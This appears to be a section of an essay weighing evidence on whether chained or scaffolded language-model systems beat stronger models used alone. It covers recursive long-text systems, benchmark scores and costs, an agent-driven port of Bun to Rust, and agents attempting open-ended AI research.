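Zhang and colleagues' recursive system for long texts allows a cleaner comparison, because they also tested it with some parts removed. The table shows how GPT-5 performed alone, with programs it wrote to search the text, and with the full system, in which those programs could also call a model.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Programs without calls | Full system | Average cost, alone and with the full system |
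|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about computer code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | $0.13 and $0.11 |
| Questions about 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | None given and $0.99 |
| Classifying and counting entries | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | $0.14 and $0.43 |
| Finding pairs of entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | $0.16 and $0.33 |

GPT-5's score of zero on 1,000 documents means little, because the documents come to at least 6 million tokens and GPT-5 could take in only 272,000. Some of the code was also too long for it. The last two tasks are the fairer comparison, since their text fit in the context window. The full system clearly did better on those tasks, though at two to three times the cost.

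The middle column shows where the gains came from. For the 1,000 documents, GPT-5 needed a way to search them, and the extra calls added only about three points. Counting entries by type, however, requires understanding each entry. Without the extra calls, the model had to rely on keywords and did worse than GPT-5 reading the whole text. Adding the calls raised its score by 20 points.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the system with GPT-5.2 on problems that need a very long chain of connected steps. The overall score rose from 38.7% to 50.6%, but results varied widely by field. Scores rose from 36.6% to 93.0% in chess and from 53.6% to 86.7% in logic, but fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. When the researchers gave the model hints on how to divide the problems, the system beat GPT-5.2 alone in every field, reaching 32.0% in mathematics and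 99.0% in chess.

The model could divide some kinds of problem well by itself, but for mathematics and computer science the chain helped only after people had explained how to divide the problems. This supports the sceptics' point that people may still be doing the most difficult part of the work when a chain succeeds. It doesn't support their claim that chaining adds nothing, because the hints worked in combination with chained calls, and nobody reported that they worked without them.

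A small replication suggests that the benefit also depends on the model. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Kimi K2 scored 86.6% by itself on classifying and counting entries, but only 60.0% in the recursive system. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0% to 42.1%, but it had scored zero by itself because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so the increase is weak evidence of better reasoning. Each condition had only 20 questions and one run, so the exact figures are unreliable.

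Allowing the calls to make further calls had mixed effects too. With GPT-5, two more layers raised the score for finding pairs from 58.0 to 76.0. In the replication, a second layer hurt both models on the counting task. On a simple search for one phrase, DeepSeek by itself took 3.6 seconds and got everything right, but with two layers it took almost six minutes and its accuracy fell to 70%. In one case, asked to find "magic numbers" hidden in the text, it gave the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead.

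### Whether better models overtake scaffolds

A chained system can be the best available solution for a short time. In February 2026 Johan Land scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder set of grid puzzles, with a chained system he had designed for them. Later that month Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% without Land's system. Some of that score may have come from practice, since ARC puzzles had apparently been in the training data of an earlier Gemini model, but Land's system was no longer needed to solve the puzzles.

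Something similar seems to have happened in mathematics. In May 2026 Google's AI co-mathematician, a system of agents for mathematical research, scored 48% on Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath. In September OpenAI reported 97.6% for Astra. But the two scores come from different versions of the test. In June Epoch AI released a corrected version, with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

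The corrections could account for a lot of the difference. If 42% of the Tier 4 problems had also been faulty, and every fault had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect system would have scored only 58% on the old version. The true effect was probably smaller than this worst case. Google's and OpenAI's scaffolds also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model. It does show that a newer model with its developer's own tools had little need for Google's arrangement of agents.

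Neither case shows that a scaffold adds nothing to a better model. Testing that would require comparing the new model in the old chain with the new model alone. In the Game of 24, the stronger model gained far more from tree search than the weaker one did. But when a model already scores near the top of a test, a scaffold can add almost nothing to its score and still adds to the cost of running it.

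Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* argues that much of the improvement that companies credit to better models comes from better scaffolds. Its author, who is building a product for making multi-agent chatbots, says that the software company Cursor scored 46% or 80% with the same model, depending on the scaffold. The article also cites Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with a better one. But it wrongly treats the lower score as about equal to that of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% with the standard scaffold. On that test, the better model therefore added about 55 percentage points and the better scaffold another 37.

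The scaffold that helped Astra is probably more likely to remain useful than Land's, because it preserved the model's reasoning instead of supplying a method. A newer model may need less advice about a particular puzzle, but it will still have a limited context window and lose whatever the scaffold throws away. Kim and colleagues' results loosely fit this view, because their single agents also had tools and a record of past actions, and adding more agents often didn't help.

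Developers can also train a model to use a scaffold well. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 1,000 examples of a larger model working in their recursive system. On tasks unrelated to the examples, the trained model scored a median of 28% higher in that system than the untrained version. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that learn to open a separate context for a subproblem, solve it there and return only the answer. As models learn to do this themselves, the chain's success depends less on its designer, though the chain still makes many separate calls.

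People found arrangements that worked, and better models then made some of them unnecessary, which is close to what one of the optimists expected in 2023. Anthropic saw the same thing on a smaller scale, when upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than giving Sonnet 3.7 twice the token budget did.

### Programs and research studies

Most of these tests have a known answer. Two projects from July 2026 tried chained systems on larger pieces of work, with very different results.

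One engineer used about 50 agent workflows to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, to the programming language Rust. Porting a program means rewriting it in another language while keeping its behaviour the same, which would normally be a large job for a team of programmers. The result seems to contradict the view that agents are no use for programming because the parts of a program depend on one another.

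But a port comes with an unusually complete specification. The old program shows what the new one has to do, tests written for the old program can check the new one, and the existing files and functions show how to divide up the work. People had supplied the design and a standard of success before the agents began, and the engineer directed the agents while they worked. Inventing Bun would have been a much harder test of general intelligence. The port also doesn't show how well a single agent would have done with the same amount of computation.

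Kirgis and colleagues gave agents more freedom in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took research questions from two unpublished AI papers and had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to answer them. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. A further attempt at one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

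People supplied only the questions and the final judgement, so this is a better test than the port of whether a chain can direct its own work. Two studies are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. Researchers who have published a paper on a question may favour their own way of answering it, but they also know better than most people what a good answer would require. Both models are older than Astra, and nobody seems to have published a repetition of the experiment with it.

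The agents' engineering skill wasn't enough to produce research that the authors would accept. When agents port a program, they can tell from a failed test that something is wrong, but a study can run without errors and still not answer the question. MAKER's designers chose its method in advance, whereas agents in an open-ended study have to choose one themselves, often without a reliable way to find out that they have chosen badly.
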